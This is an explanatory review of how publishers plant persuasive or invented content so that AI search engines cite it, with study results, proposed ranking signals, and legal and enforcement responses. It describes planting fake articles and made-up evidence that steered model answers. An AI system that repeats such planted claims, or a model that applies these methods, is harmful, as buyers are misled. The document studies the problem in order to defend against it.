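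The language model then reads several pages that all agree. Its training is unlikely to help, because nobody had written about the concept when the model learned from the web. It could treat the lack of other sources as a warning, but a real product launched last week would also have few sources. An engine that refused to answer in such cases would be less useful for news.

An invented claim also usually has no page contradicting it until somebody notices the hoax. Doctors don't publish articles saying that an unheard-of disease doesn't exist, and Google doesn't post notices about updates it hasn't made.

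This weakness is limited because people seldom ask about things they've never heard of. A more likely victim is someone who sees an ad for a dubious purifier, asks an AI search engine whether it works, and gets an answer based on the seller's own posts.

### Does it carry over to contested questions?

The posts about junior programmers are the Fudan study's only direct test of this question, and they mostly failed. Seven of the ten engines didn't cite them during the week of daily questions. The other three gave 85 answers from the day each first cited a post. Of those answers, 16 cited a post and 3 repeated an invented detail.

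Competition from other pages could explain much of this. Suppose an engine chose 20 candidates at random from all the pages that match a question. If nine planted pages were the only matches, it would find only those, but if 900 other pages also matched, it would have about an 18% chance of finding even one planted page. Real engines don't choose at random, and a page written for the question should do better than that, but planted pages would still face far more competition when many other pages match.

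The keyboard complicates the explanation because nobody had written about it before either, yet seven engines didn't cite it that week. The researchers' questions moved from a buyer's needs to a decision to purchase, and many pages about real keyboards can answer such questions. So competition from other relevant pages seems to protect an answer, even when none of them contradicts the particular claim. This is an inference, since the topic, the amount of competition and the type of question all changed together, and Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate one cause.

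Chu and Hou found a similar effect of competition in a test without search. When one of the nine invented brands cited made-up clinical evidence, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine did, its share recovered to 93.8%. The models went back to the famous brand because every challenger had the same kind of evidence, not because they had checked the claims more carefully.

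Crowding protects the answer that most of the existing pages give, whether or not it is accurate. If most of them are wrong, it keeps out a page that is right. This could happen on health questions, where White and his co-author found a bias in the indexed pages.

A better test would plant the same kind of harmless claim for questions with no other matching pages, then for questions with ten, a hundred and a thousand, all phrased in the same form. If citations of the planted claims fell steadily as the number of matching pages rose, competition would be the likely cause.

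### How close the experiments come

The table compares the main experiments with the test of the Alder and the Birch.

| Experiment | Was relevance held fixed? | Did persuasiveness vary? | Did accuracy vary? | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | No, they varied it too | Yes | No, neither side had a "correct" label | Which passage the answer agreed with |
| Filandrianos and colleagues | Mostly, through a fixed product list | Yes | No, the products were fictitious | Recommendations |
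| Chu and Hou, persuasion test | Mostly, through identical specifications | Yes | No, with no matching true claims | Recommendations |
| *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* | Candidates supplied directly | Yes, through labels and phrases | Partly, since choices could be right or wrong | Correct choices |
| Liu and colleagues | No, the topics differed | No | No, every article contained inventions | Citations and repeated details |

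The first four studies can separate persuasion from some other influences, but they didn't test whether a page could get through a live search. The Fudan study did test that, but it had no accurate pages to compare with the planted ones. Even together, these results don't show that persuasive false content beats accurate content on live search engines, because none of these studies compared the two there.

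The gap has practical as well as scientific causes. Posting a persuasive falsehood about a real purifier could mislead buyers, so researchers have good reason to use fictional subjects. But fictional subjects have no accurate pages for the false ones to compete with. Researchers could instead run the full test on a private copy of part of the web, using a search engine and a language model that are closed to the public.

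### Optimized pages can be the better pages

These experiments were designed to find weaknesses, so they provide little evidence about what most publishers do. Liu and colleagues, for example, deliberately wrote false articles. Optimization can also help readers, as when a laboratory gives its report a plain title and puts the answer in the first paragraph.

The earlier rewriting experiments give mixed evidence on whether optimization makes content less accurate. The GEO paper's prompts for adding statistics allowed invented figures, but volunteers in Bagga and colleagues' study judged the rewritten listings largely faithful, and AutoGEO's developers report that their rewrites didn't make answers less useful. The most effective kind of edit in Wan and colleagues' study left most of the text unchanged and made its connection to the question clearer. Such an edit would help a false page, but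 also an honest one whose answer was hard to find.

Even the strongest result for persuasion reflects partly reasonable behavior. If one of two otherwise identical creams has passed a peer-reviewed trial, a good adviser should recommend that one. The models gave weight to clinical evidence, as a careful shopper might, but they didn't check whether the trial existed. A brand with a real trial would presumably benefit from the same behavior. Chu and Hou argue that platforms need to verify sources so that fabricated endorsements don't distort recommendations. Ignoring all claims of evidence would be a cruder remedy because it would also penalize companies that tested their products.

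## What could replace clicks as the sign of a good source?

People click fewer links when an AI summary answers their question, so ranking systems that learn from clicks get less data. Researchers are testing other signals, such as readers' ratings of the answer, whether a page helps a language model answer correctly, how a document performs in use, and how often a source agrees with others. Some of these are closer to measuring accuracy than clicks are, but each fails if the people or pages it relies on are wrong.

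### Fewer clicks, from different questions

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) clearly shows the drop in clicks. It analyzed what 900 American adults did online in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
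| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed one for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a company's name usually wants to visit its website, while someone who asks a question may be satisfied with a fact on the results page. Pew Research Center also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page when they searched in March.

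Suppose a search engine logs 1,000 visits to its results pages, 180 of them with summaries. At these rates, the pages with summaries produce about 14 clicks on ordinary results and the other 820 produce 123. If people had clicked at the 15% rate on every page, there would have been 150 clicks, so the log loses only about 8% of them. Google could cope with that loss, since RankEmbed needs far less data than its earlier models did. The change in the mix of searches matters more, because pages with summaries make up 18% of the visits but only about 10% of the clicks. This leaves the training data with too few of the long questions that people bring to AI search engines.

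A language model can supply the missing labels cheaply. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) used an open model to label about 2.6 million query-page pairs from the logs of two Chinese search engines, Sogou and Baidu. Their best method took 7.6 hours on eight processors, which would cost about $49 at the rental price they give. They then trained one cross-encoder on clicks and another of the same kind on the model's labels, and tested both against human judgments. The scores below are for Baidu, and a score of 1 means a perfect order.

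| Type of query | Trained on clicks | Trained on the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Moderately common | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Rare | 0.571 | 0.621 |

The model's labels did best on rare queries, where few people have clicked anything. Clicks did slightly better on frequent queries, which Yu and colleagues attribute to what clicks reveal about a page's authority and quality. When many pages match a popular query, people still prefer some websites to others, and the reasons are hard for a model to infer from the text alone. Giving the model each website's PageRank didn't help. Training on both clicks and the model's labels worked better than training on either alone.

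This provides more labels, but they still don't reliably show whether a page is accurate. The model rated pages mainly on whether they matched the query, so it could give the same high mark to the list with made-up test figures and the laboratory's report.

### Readers' ratings of the whole answer

AI search engines already collect some feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but it is hard to tell from a rating which page made the answer good or bad. If a reader dislikes the answer about purifiers and smoke, the engine may have written poor sub-queries, retrieved the wrong pages, or misread a good one. The reader may also have found the answer too long.

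Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NExT-Search*, describe AI search as having a disconnected feedback loop, because a rating of an AI answer applies to the whole process, whereas a click in ordinary search applies to one result. They propose letting interested readers correct each step, by deleting a sub-query, moving a source up the list or fixing a sentence. For other readers, a software agent would learn their preferences and suggest the corrections. Readers could also sell their corrections to others with similar questions.

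The proposal is plausible but untested, since the paper is a perspective piece without experiments. Few readers who want an answer in ten seconds are likely to reorder its sources, and an agent that imitates readers would also imitate their mistakes. The plan for retraining the retriever would count pages cited in answers as positive examples, so if the engine cited the false list once, that citation would become a reason to retrieve the list again. The retriever could also learn the language model's position bias.

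Even a perfectly traced rating would only measure what readers like. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who asked a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems and chose one. They then estimated how each feature of an answer was related to its chance of winning:

chance that answer A beats answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(difference in the systems' strength + β × difference in the feature))

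A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tended to win. For the total number of citations, β was 0.21. The researchers also had a language model check whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported the sentences they were attached to. β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise even, one more unit of supporting citations on the study's scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57.2%, while one more unit of irrelevant citations raises it to 56.7%. Citations that contradicted the sentence had no significant effect.

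So voters rewarded irrelevant links almost as much as useful ones. An engine trained on these votes could learn to add links for show, much as a retriever trained on clicks can learn to favor catchy titles. But the evidence is correlational, and answers with more links may have been better in ways the analysis missed. The voters had also chosen to compare AI systems on a testing website, so they may not judge answers as ordinary searchers do.

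Answers that cited social media or community platforms such as Substack also did slightly better in the votes, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent news. Those are sensible reasons to reject a source, but they have little to do with whether its facts are right.

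### Pages that lead to the right answer

A search company could also test pages on the language model itself. It would show the model a page, ask a question whose answer is known, and check whether the page helps. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of retrieval, defines a page's usefulness as how much it improves the quality of the model's answer, such as its correctness.

W-RAG is an early method that turns this idea into training labels. Nian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *W-RAG*, start with questions that come with a reference answer:

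1. BM25 fetches 100 passages for the question.
2. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, reads one passage at a time together with the question. The program records how likely the model would be to write the reference answer.
3. The passage that makes the reference answer most likely becomes the positive example.
4. The retriever trains on these examples with a contrastive loss, as it would on clicked pages.

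The score in the second step is an average over the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

score = (1 ÷ number of tokens in the answer) × sum over tokens of log(probability of the token, given the passage, the question and the earlier tokens)

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they are long.

The table compares a retriever before this training, after it, and after training on human labels for the same questions. The score measures how many words the final answers share with the reference answers, with 100 for a perfect match.

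| Source of the questions | Before training | W-RAG labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 55.0 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| Bing searches | 31.1 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| Questions written by annotators | 43.5 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| Short questions about people, places and things | 37.8 | 41.6 | 42.3 |

W-RAG captured much of the benefit of human labels on three of the sets and did slightly better than them on the Bing searches. It required no human judgments of passages, but the 2,000 training questions in each set needed 200,000 runs of the model, or about two days on one processor. The experiment also suggests that conventional relevance is a rough guide to usefulness. On the annotators' questions, BM25 placed about twice as many of the relevant passages in its top five as another retriever, which Nian and colleagues had trained with W-RAG. Yet the model answered better from that retriever's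 passages.

The method works only if the reference answer is right. Suppose the laboratory's report names the Alder as the best purifier for smoke, while the lively list picks the Birch on the strength of its made-up figures. After reading either page, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the brand that the page recommends, 0.1 to the other brand, and 0.8 to the word "purifier" that follows. The scores are:

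| Page | Reference answer is "Alder purifier" | Reference answer is "Birch purifier" |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's report | −0.16 | −1.26 |
| List with made-up figures | −1.26 | −0.16 |

If the person who wrote the reference answer had trusted the list, training would rank the list higher and the report lower. This could plausibly happen, because Nian and colleagues suggest taking questions and answers from websites such as Quora and Stack Overflow, where an accepted answer could repeat the same false figures. The formula would also reward a slideshow that names the Alder without giving reasons, since the model only needs the name.

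Later work has tried to improve on this score. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) compares three rewards for a retriever: how well it ranks pages that already have relevance labels, how closely the final answer matches a reference answer, and an equal mix of the two. The mix would reduce the effect of a wrong reference answer, because half of the reward would come from the relevance labels, but it wouldn't protect the report if the labels also favored the list.

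Scoring a passage by how closely a model's answer matches a reference answer can miss relevant passages, even when the reference answer is correct. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) examined eRAG, a labeling method that shows a model one passage, has it answer the question, and compares the wording with the reference answer. For 87% of the queries, at least one of the 25 retrieved passages was relevant. But when eRAG's scores were used to choose the best five passages, only 71% to 77% of the selections included a relevant one. Some of these errors may occur because a model that already knows an answer can give it regardless of what the passage contains.

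Another approach is to label whether a passage supports an answer, rather than just whether it is relevant. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) found that using such labels to choose hard negatives didn't reliably produce a better retriever. According to *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), passages that help one language model also don't necessarily help another, so a company might have to relabel its pages whenever it changed models.

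### Learning from documents in use

A system can also record which documents contained what people asked for. Movellan, Bilkhu and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Apple, described in *BRAG*, for the memory of AI assistants, which have to search months of notes and conversations. After each search, a "curator" marks which of the retrieved passages, if any, contains the requested information. The curator can be a language model that reads the passages, or a program that infers this from what the user does next.

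BRAG uses these marks in two ways. It moves the vectors that represent a document toward the queries that the document has answered, so that similar queries find it more easily. It also stores an estimate of how useful the document is and a number for how much evidence the estimate rests on. When the curator marks a document as useful, the estimate changes as follows:

new estimate = (old estimate × evidence + 1) ÷ (evidence + 1)

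In the main experiment, a new document started with an estimate of 0.85 and evidence worth 10 observations. One mark raised the estimate to 9.5 ÷ 11 = 0.86. The estimate for an unused document fell toward 0.12, covering half the remaining distance every 90 days. BRAG ranks documents by multiplying each one's match with the query by its odds, which are the estimate divided by one minus the estimate.

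The team tested this on nine months of one user's notes, with questions an AI agent had written about documents the system had already seen in use. BRAG ranked the right passage first for 97% of new questions, compared with 44% for plain vector search. On two public tests of assistants' memory, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 70% on one and from 46% to 55% on the other. BRAG was also better than older feedback methods at finding a new fact that had replaced an old one.

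The method did worse on subjects nobody had asked about before. In one of the public tests, accuracy on such questions fell by almost 8 percentage points, because documents with a record of use had moved ahead of the right ones. A revised version recovered most of the loss in retrieval. The weakness is the same one the click prior had with obscure pages, and it could be worse for seasonal topics. If the laboratory's report starts with an estimate of 0.85 and nobody asks about smoke for the 90 days after fire season, its estimate falls to 0.485 and its odds fall from 5.7 to 0.94. The report would then need about six times as strong a match to keep the same score.

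BRAG tolerated the curator's mistakes well. When the researchers added 30% extra wrong marks, the share of questions with the right text in the top five fell by only 0.2 percentage points on one of the public tests. But the experiment simulated a curator who makes mistakes and didn't test a company trying to promote one page. On the open web, a publisher could also benefit from the high starting estimate by reposting the same claims on a new page.

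The curator checks whether a document contains the requested information, not whether the information is true. That is reasonable for a person's own notes, where the assistant mostly has to find the latest version of something. But for a question about purifiers, the list's invented smoke figures would pass this check. In the test closest to web search, which used click logs from the health search engine Trip, the revised BRAG only roughly matched an older feedback method, and it did worse when both could choose from more candidates.

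### Weighting pages by the reliability of their source

The methods so far learn about individual pages or passages. Hwang and colleagues instead ask which sources usually get things right. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate this by comparing sources with one another:

1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. The system answers a set of test questions from each source separately, and a weighted vote picks one answer to each question.
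3. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that agree with the winning ones. Questions it can't answer don't count.
4. The source's new weight is the number of sources × its reliability − 1. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

To answer a user's question, the system consults the most reliable sources with relevant information and takes another weighted vote. In one example, it checked six sources for the start date of the eighth season of the television series *Shameless*. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. The first two had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.92, for a total of 1.48. The third had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the system chose its answer, which was correct.

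The system usually needed to consult only four sources per question. With 1,000 simulated sources, it answered 76.8% of questions correctly using four and 78.0% using all of them. Using four reduced the cost per question from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent, excluding the cost of estimating the sources' reliabilities beforehand.

Hwang and colleagues also tested their method on two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. The method estimated that 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0% of the claims were true, while fact-checking gave 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. The estimates were all within 8 percentage points of the fact-checked figures, but the test covered only three accounts. The researchers warn that the method is harder to apply to specialized topics, where few other sources exist, and that it reacts slowly if a trusted account is hacked.

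A more basic weakness is that the method measures agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose nine websites discuss which purifier removes smoke best, and five of them have copied the list's false answer. If all the test questions concern that answer, it wins the first vote five to four. The five copying websites then get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 8, while the four websites with the correct answer get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. When the vote is repeated with these weights, the false answer wins by a larger margin. Such a majority can arise without coordination, as shown by the AI-written blogs that repeated news of an imaginary Google update. A wider set of test questions would help, because the copying websites might be wrong about other things, but a patient publisher could get those right on purpose.

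Search engines could also rank pages partly by the type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a page's similarity to the query by a number for its source type. In a small test on 120 health documents, this reduced the retrieval of planted content. If laboratories got a factor of 1.0 and shopping blogs 0.8, a laboratory report with a similarity of 0.70 would keep that score, while a shopping blog's list would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 and rank below it. But the rule would also lower the score of a shopping blogger who had tested every product honestly.

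*ReliableRAG* (2026) uses a language model to score each document's credibility from 0 to 10. For each question, its tests include three false documents that give the same wrong answer. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates sources' reliability scores from user feedback, so it still depends on users recognizing wrong answers.

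Reliability scores for whole websites can also help unreliable pages. A high score for the public platforms that the Fudan researchers used would have helped their invented articles, unless the system scored each author separately.

### Which signal comes closest to accuracy?

The studies used different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable. The ratings below are judgments based on how each method works and how it did in its own tests.

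| Signal | Cost | Resistance to manipulation | Closeness to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the whole answer | Low for votes, high if readers have to correct each step | Weak, since irrelevant citations can win votes | Low, because readers often don't know the right answer |
| Whether a page leads to the right answer | High, with many model runs and a supply of checked answers | Good if outsiders can't influence the reference answers | High for questions with one checked answer, low if the reference is wrong |
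| Usefulness of documents in use | Low per document, plus the curator | Good against random errors, unknown against a deliberate campaign | Low on the open web, because false information can fit the question |
| Reliability of the source | Moderate, with regular re-estimation | Good against scattered falsehoods, weak against copies that agree | High where many independent sources cover the subject |

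Checked reference answers and source reliability scores come closest to measuring accuracy, and each could partly make up for the other's weakness. In the example with five copied websites, the false answer wins because the system treats the majority's answer as correct. If people checked that question and entered the laboratory's answer, the five copies would score 0 on it, and adding fifty more copies wouldn't change that. The system could then use the resulting reliability scores to help choose answers to questions that nobody had checked.

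Someone would still have to pay for the checking, an expense that clicks and language-model labels avoid. Google already pays human raters, but a rater who knows little about purifiers can't reliably judge a review of one. With a limited budget, it would be sensible to check sources for health and money questions first, because a wrong source can do the most harm there. For a new purifier with one laboratory test and a dozen enthusiastic reviews, an engine may have no reliable signal, and its answer should tell the reader that the evidence is thin.

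## What do search companies and the law do about content made to be cited?

Google treats attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, and American, European and Chinese laws already prohibit much of the deception involved, such as fake reviews. Enforcement has been rare. Chinese regulators fined two GEO companies small amounts in 2026. No comparable American or European case had surfaced by late November, though a minor one could easily have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear what should happen when a paid article is properly labeled but the AI summary omits the label.

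### What the companies say

Google has the most detailed public rules. On May 15, 2026, it changed its documentation to say that its spam policies cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), this clarified existing rules and added none. Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". If its automated systems or human reviewers find a violation, the website can rank lower or disappear from the results.

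Google (2026) announced its guide for website owners on the same day. The guide is milder about paid or planted praise than the spam policies are. It lists "inauthentic mentions" among the tactics that owners can ignore, because seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Google offers no figures to support this claim about the tactic's effectiveness.

The spam policies apply to Google Search, and the Gemini app is a separate product. In the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, a Google spokesman said Gemini's models use filtering and other quality checks to prevent large-scale gaming. It's unclear from his statement whether a page that Google demotes as spam in Search also ranks lower in FastSearch, which uses fewer ranking signals.

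OpenAI said in the same report that it takes steps to detect, disrupt and expose sources that have low credibility or that it suspects of covert influence. It didn't define low credibility, and Perplexity's testimony about "high-quality sources" was no more specific. According to court filings mentioned in the report, OpenAI also buys scraped Google results, so ChatGPT may benefit indirectly when Google removes spam.

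Outsiders can check some results of these policies but not the reasons behind them. Google gives website owners a report on how their pages perform in its AI features. Microsoft's version for Bing, in preview since February 2026, includes citation counts and the searches that found each page, according to Rijo. A researcher could not learn from either report how many pages the company rejected as spam, or how many of those were not actually spam.

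Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a search company has penalized a site. In January 2026, several software companies lost 30% to 50% of their visibility in Google's ordinary results within weeks, Search Engine Land reported. The losses were concentrated in sections full of "best" lists, where the publisher usually ranked itself first. Google hadn't confirmed any update that month, so the lists are only a plausible cause.

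### Three cases near the line

Suppose the laboratory publishes a page called "Which air purifier removes smoke best?" that answers the question in the first paragraph and includes its measurements. Google's guide encourages this kind of first-hand content. The laboratory would break Google's rule against "scaled content abuse" if it also generated 200 nearly identical pages, one for each wording of the question, mainly to influence rankings or AI answers.

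At least one government promotes honest optimization for AI search. *Generative Engine Optimization (GEO)* (2026), a leaflet from Bavaria's economy ministry (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft, Landesentwicklung und Energie), presents GEO to retailers as a way to help AI systems understand the retailers' information correctly and use it as a source.

Suppose the company that makes the Birch publishes "10 best purifiers for smoke" and puts the Birch first. None of the examples in Google's spam policies describes exactly this, although hundreds of such lists could count as scaled content abuse. A Google spokesperson told The Verge that Google knows about low-quality lists of this kind and has protections against common forms of manipulation, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026). Because that statement is about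 low-quality lists, a manufacturer that really tested ten machines and published the measurements would probably stay within the rules, while one that made up the scores would not.

The tactic can also backfire. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the consultant Lily Ray reports that Google's AI answers may cite a small company's list but recommend the competitors on it. If that happened to the Birch's maker, it would lose the sale to a competitor from its own list.

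In the third case, the same company pays 20 forum members to praise the Birch, and none of them mentions the money. If the posts link to the company's shop, they clearly count as link spam under Google's policy, which prohibits paying for posts with links that pass on ranking credit. But an AI answer can pick up a brand name from a post without any link. For posts like that, Google would have to rely on its broader bans on spammy forum posts and on manipulating AI responses. A paid post that reads like an ordinary owner's opinion is hard to recognize as spam or manipulation.

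Google treats some paid content differently depending on where the searcher lives. Its site reputation policy covers outside content that a well-known website hosts mainly to benefit from that website's ranking. One of its examples is an unsigned article on a business publication's website that links to a marketplace for CBD oils. Reviewers can penalize such a page in results outside the European Economic Area, while inside it Google may instead rank the page on its own merits, separately from its host.

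### Reviews and hidden payment in American and European law

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, prohibits businesses from writing or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. Businesses also can't buy such reviews if they know or should know that they are fake, pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive, or present a review site that they control as independent. Separate FTC guidance calls for clear disclosure when a company has paid someone who endorses its product.

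The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair. A trader can't pose as a consumer, commission fake reviews, or pay for editorial content that promotes a product without making the payment clear. A service that provides search results must also disclose any payment it received for ranking a product higher.

| Case | United States | European Union |
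|---|---|---|
| Accurate page for a common question | Lawful | Lawful |
| Company's list that ranks itself first | Lawful if the company is open about its interest and invents nothing, prohibited if its own review site poses as independent | Lawful on the same conditions, otherwise likely to be a misleading practice |
| Undisclosed payment for forum posts | Prohibited if the posters never used the machine, otherwise probably deceptive because the payment is hidden | Prohibited if it amounts to a fake endorsement or a trader posing as a consumer, otherwise likely to be a misleading omission |

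Search Engine Land, which applied FTC guidance to lists in which companies rank their own products, also concluded that a company may include its own product in a comparison. The legal risk rises when the list implies objectivity it doesn't have, includes reviews of products nobody tried, or hides a business relationship.

The FTC continues to pursue fake reviews. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Charges Marketer With Using Deceptive Search Advertising And Fake Reviews* (2026) describes the agency's lawsuit against two companies that sold help with passports. The FTC alleges that they posed as the government in Google ads and posted fake reviews on Trustpilot, a review website. It doesn't accuse them of trying to influence AI answers, but those reviews would also have misled users of an AI search engine that summarized them.

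### Two fines in China

China's market regulator made AI-generated advertising one of its enforcement priorities in January 2026. On March 15, the state broadcaster CCTV drew wide attention to deceptive GEO by showing an industry insider invent a smart wristband and have GEO software write articles about it. Two hours after the first two articles appeared, a chatbot described the wristband as having invented features such as "quantum entanglement sensing", according to Chen Guici's report in the 21st Century Business Herald (2026). The insider then published 11 articles over three days, and two AI models recommended the wristband when asked for a good one.

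In June, a Beijing district regulator fined the GEO company Baifu 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. Yang Liang (2026) reports on the news site DoNews that inspectors found six plaques on the office wall, with titles such as "most influential brand in China's GEO industry", which had cost the company 2,400 yuan and came from unregistered organizations. Baifu had also published an invented AI search result that gave it a score of 99.6 and 49% of the market, and had spread such claims through several websites to improve its position in AI answers. The company accepted the penalty but said the case concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client.

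Shenzhen's regulator imposed the same fine on another small GEO provider in October. The technology site IT Home reported that the provider had probed AI models to learn what they tended to cite, then posted made-up industry scores on several social platforms. The regulator classed this as false advertising under China's unfair competition law. This case is more relevant than Baifu's to the worry about AI answers, because the provider made up the scores to make AI models more likely to cite its advertising.

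Both fined companies were GEO providers, and the fines are too small to deter many others. Chen Guici cites an estimate that China's GEO providers earned more than 4.2 billion yuan in 2024. The two fines together equal about one yuan for every 42,000 of that revenue. *Beijing Youth Daily* found in June that the business had continued after the broadcast and that more customers knew about it. The newspaper also found that providers had switched to gentler descriptions such as "source management".

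In September, China's advertising industry also issued its own voluntary five-part standard, which defines GEO, explains how to measure its results and limits what a contract may promise. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* suggests that the industry wanted to act before the government imposed stricter rules. The standard can help buyers choose an honest provider, but because it is voluntary, it does little to stop dishonest ones.

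Lawyers disagree about how well existing Chinese law covers GEO. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (2026) reports that most authorities and commentators think the laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights already apply. Shen Cheng, a partner at the law firm JunHe, told Chen Guici that the law doesn't yet settle whether GEO counts as advertising. The two fines didn't depend on the answer, because false claims about a business are unlawful whether or not they are advertisements.

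### When the label disappears

Disclosure rules depend on a person seeing the page. Suppose the Birch's maker pays a magazine for an article and the magazine prints "Sponsored" at the top. An AI search engine retrieves the text and writes "Reviewers recommend the Birch for smoke", with a link. Very few people click links in AI summaries, so hardly anyone who reads this answer will see the label.

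It is hard to say who broke the law. The manufacturer and the magazine disclosed the payment where they were supposed to. The European duty on search services concerns payments to the service itself, and nobody paid the search company. A regulator could argue that the summary is misleading anyway, but the company may not have known that the article was an advertisement.

Google allows paid links if the publisher marks them as "sponsored" in the page's code, so that they earn no ranking credit. This label covers only the link and doesn't reveal that the praise around it was also paid for. Publishers could extend the labeling to whole articles, and an AI search engine could then print "paid content" beside the citation.

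Regulators may not need to find a deceived buyer to act against a company that writes a false page only machines are likely to read. In an October 2026 article for the business newspaper Yicai, Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue that a company that invents a ranking can break Chinese law on false advertising even if no AI ever cites it. The FTC's ban on writing or selling fake reviews works similarly, since the fake review is itself the violation. This approach is practical because investigators can examine a published page, whereas an AI answer may change the next time they ask.

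Chinese law treats disrupting the AI search engine itself as a separate offense, and regulators would need more evidence to show that a company had done this. Chen Bing and Zhu recommend testing repeatedly over time and keeping records of unusual citations and of what the company posted. They add that a case would be difficult even with good evidence if a company flooded many websites with statements that are each true but together give a one-sided picture.

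German media regulators have put more of the responsibility on search companies. According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, they treat AI answers as the provider's own content, so the legal protection for platforms that pass on other people's content doesn't apply. They also require providers to be transparent about how they select and place links. The decisions were open to appeal, and they concern media diversity rather than GEO. But if courts accept the reasoning, a search company could be liable for a planted claim that its engine repeats. A Munich court has already held Google liable for false statements in AI-generated text, and Google says it will appeal.

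### Better ranking or a duty to disclose?

Arguably, search companies should deal with content made to be cited through better ranking. They can demote a page without finding out who wrote it or which country's law applies, and small publishers don't have to learn new rules. They can also demote falsehoods that nobody paid for, such as the parody diseases that reached AI answers. But ranking works poorly for new or obscure subjects, where the planted pages may be the only ones available. The public also has to trust the companies' accounts of how well it works, and the owner of a website that Google demotes automatically may never find out why.

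The argument for disclosure duties is that payment often can't be detected from the text, because a paid opinion and a sincere one can use the same words. China has dealt with a similar problem in search results. A student named Wei Zexi died of cancer after spending nearly 200,000 yuan at a hospital he had found near the top of Baidu's search results. The scandal led to rules requiring search engines to label paid results as advertising, as Chen Guici recounts. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) includes transparency among four tests for lawful GEO, along with truthfulness, legitimacy and proportionality.

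Labels also have limits. A label shows that somebody paid for a page, but the page can still be accurate, since a manufacturer can sponsor an honest test. Dishonest sellers won't label their posts. An engine that draws on 20 pages for one answer would also need a way to decide which payments mattered enough to mention.

The easiest duty to justify would be requiring the engine to keep a label that a cited page already has. The engine wouldn't have to investigate anyone, and the reader would learn that the praise for the Birch came from a sponsored article. This duty wouldn't expose the 20 paid forum members. For cases like theirs, Chen Bing and Zhu propose that sellers and GEO providers keep records of what they wrote and where and when they posted it, so that investigators can examine more than the posts.
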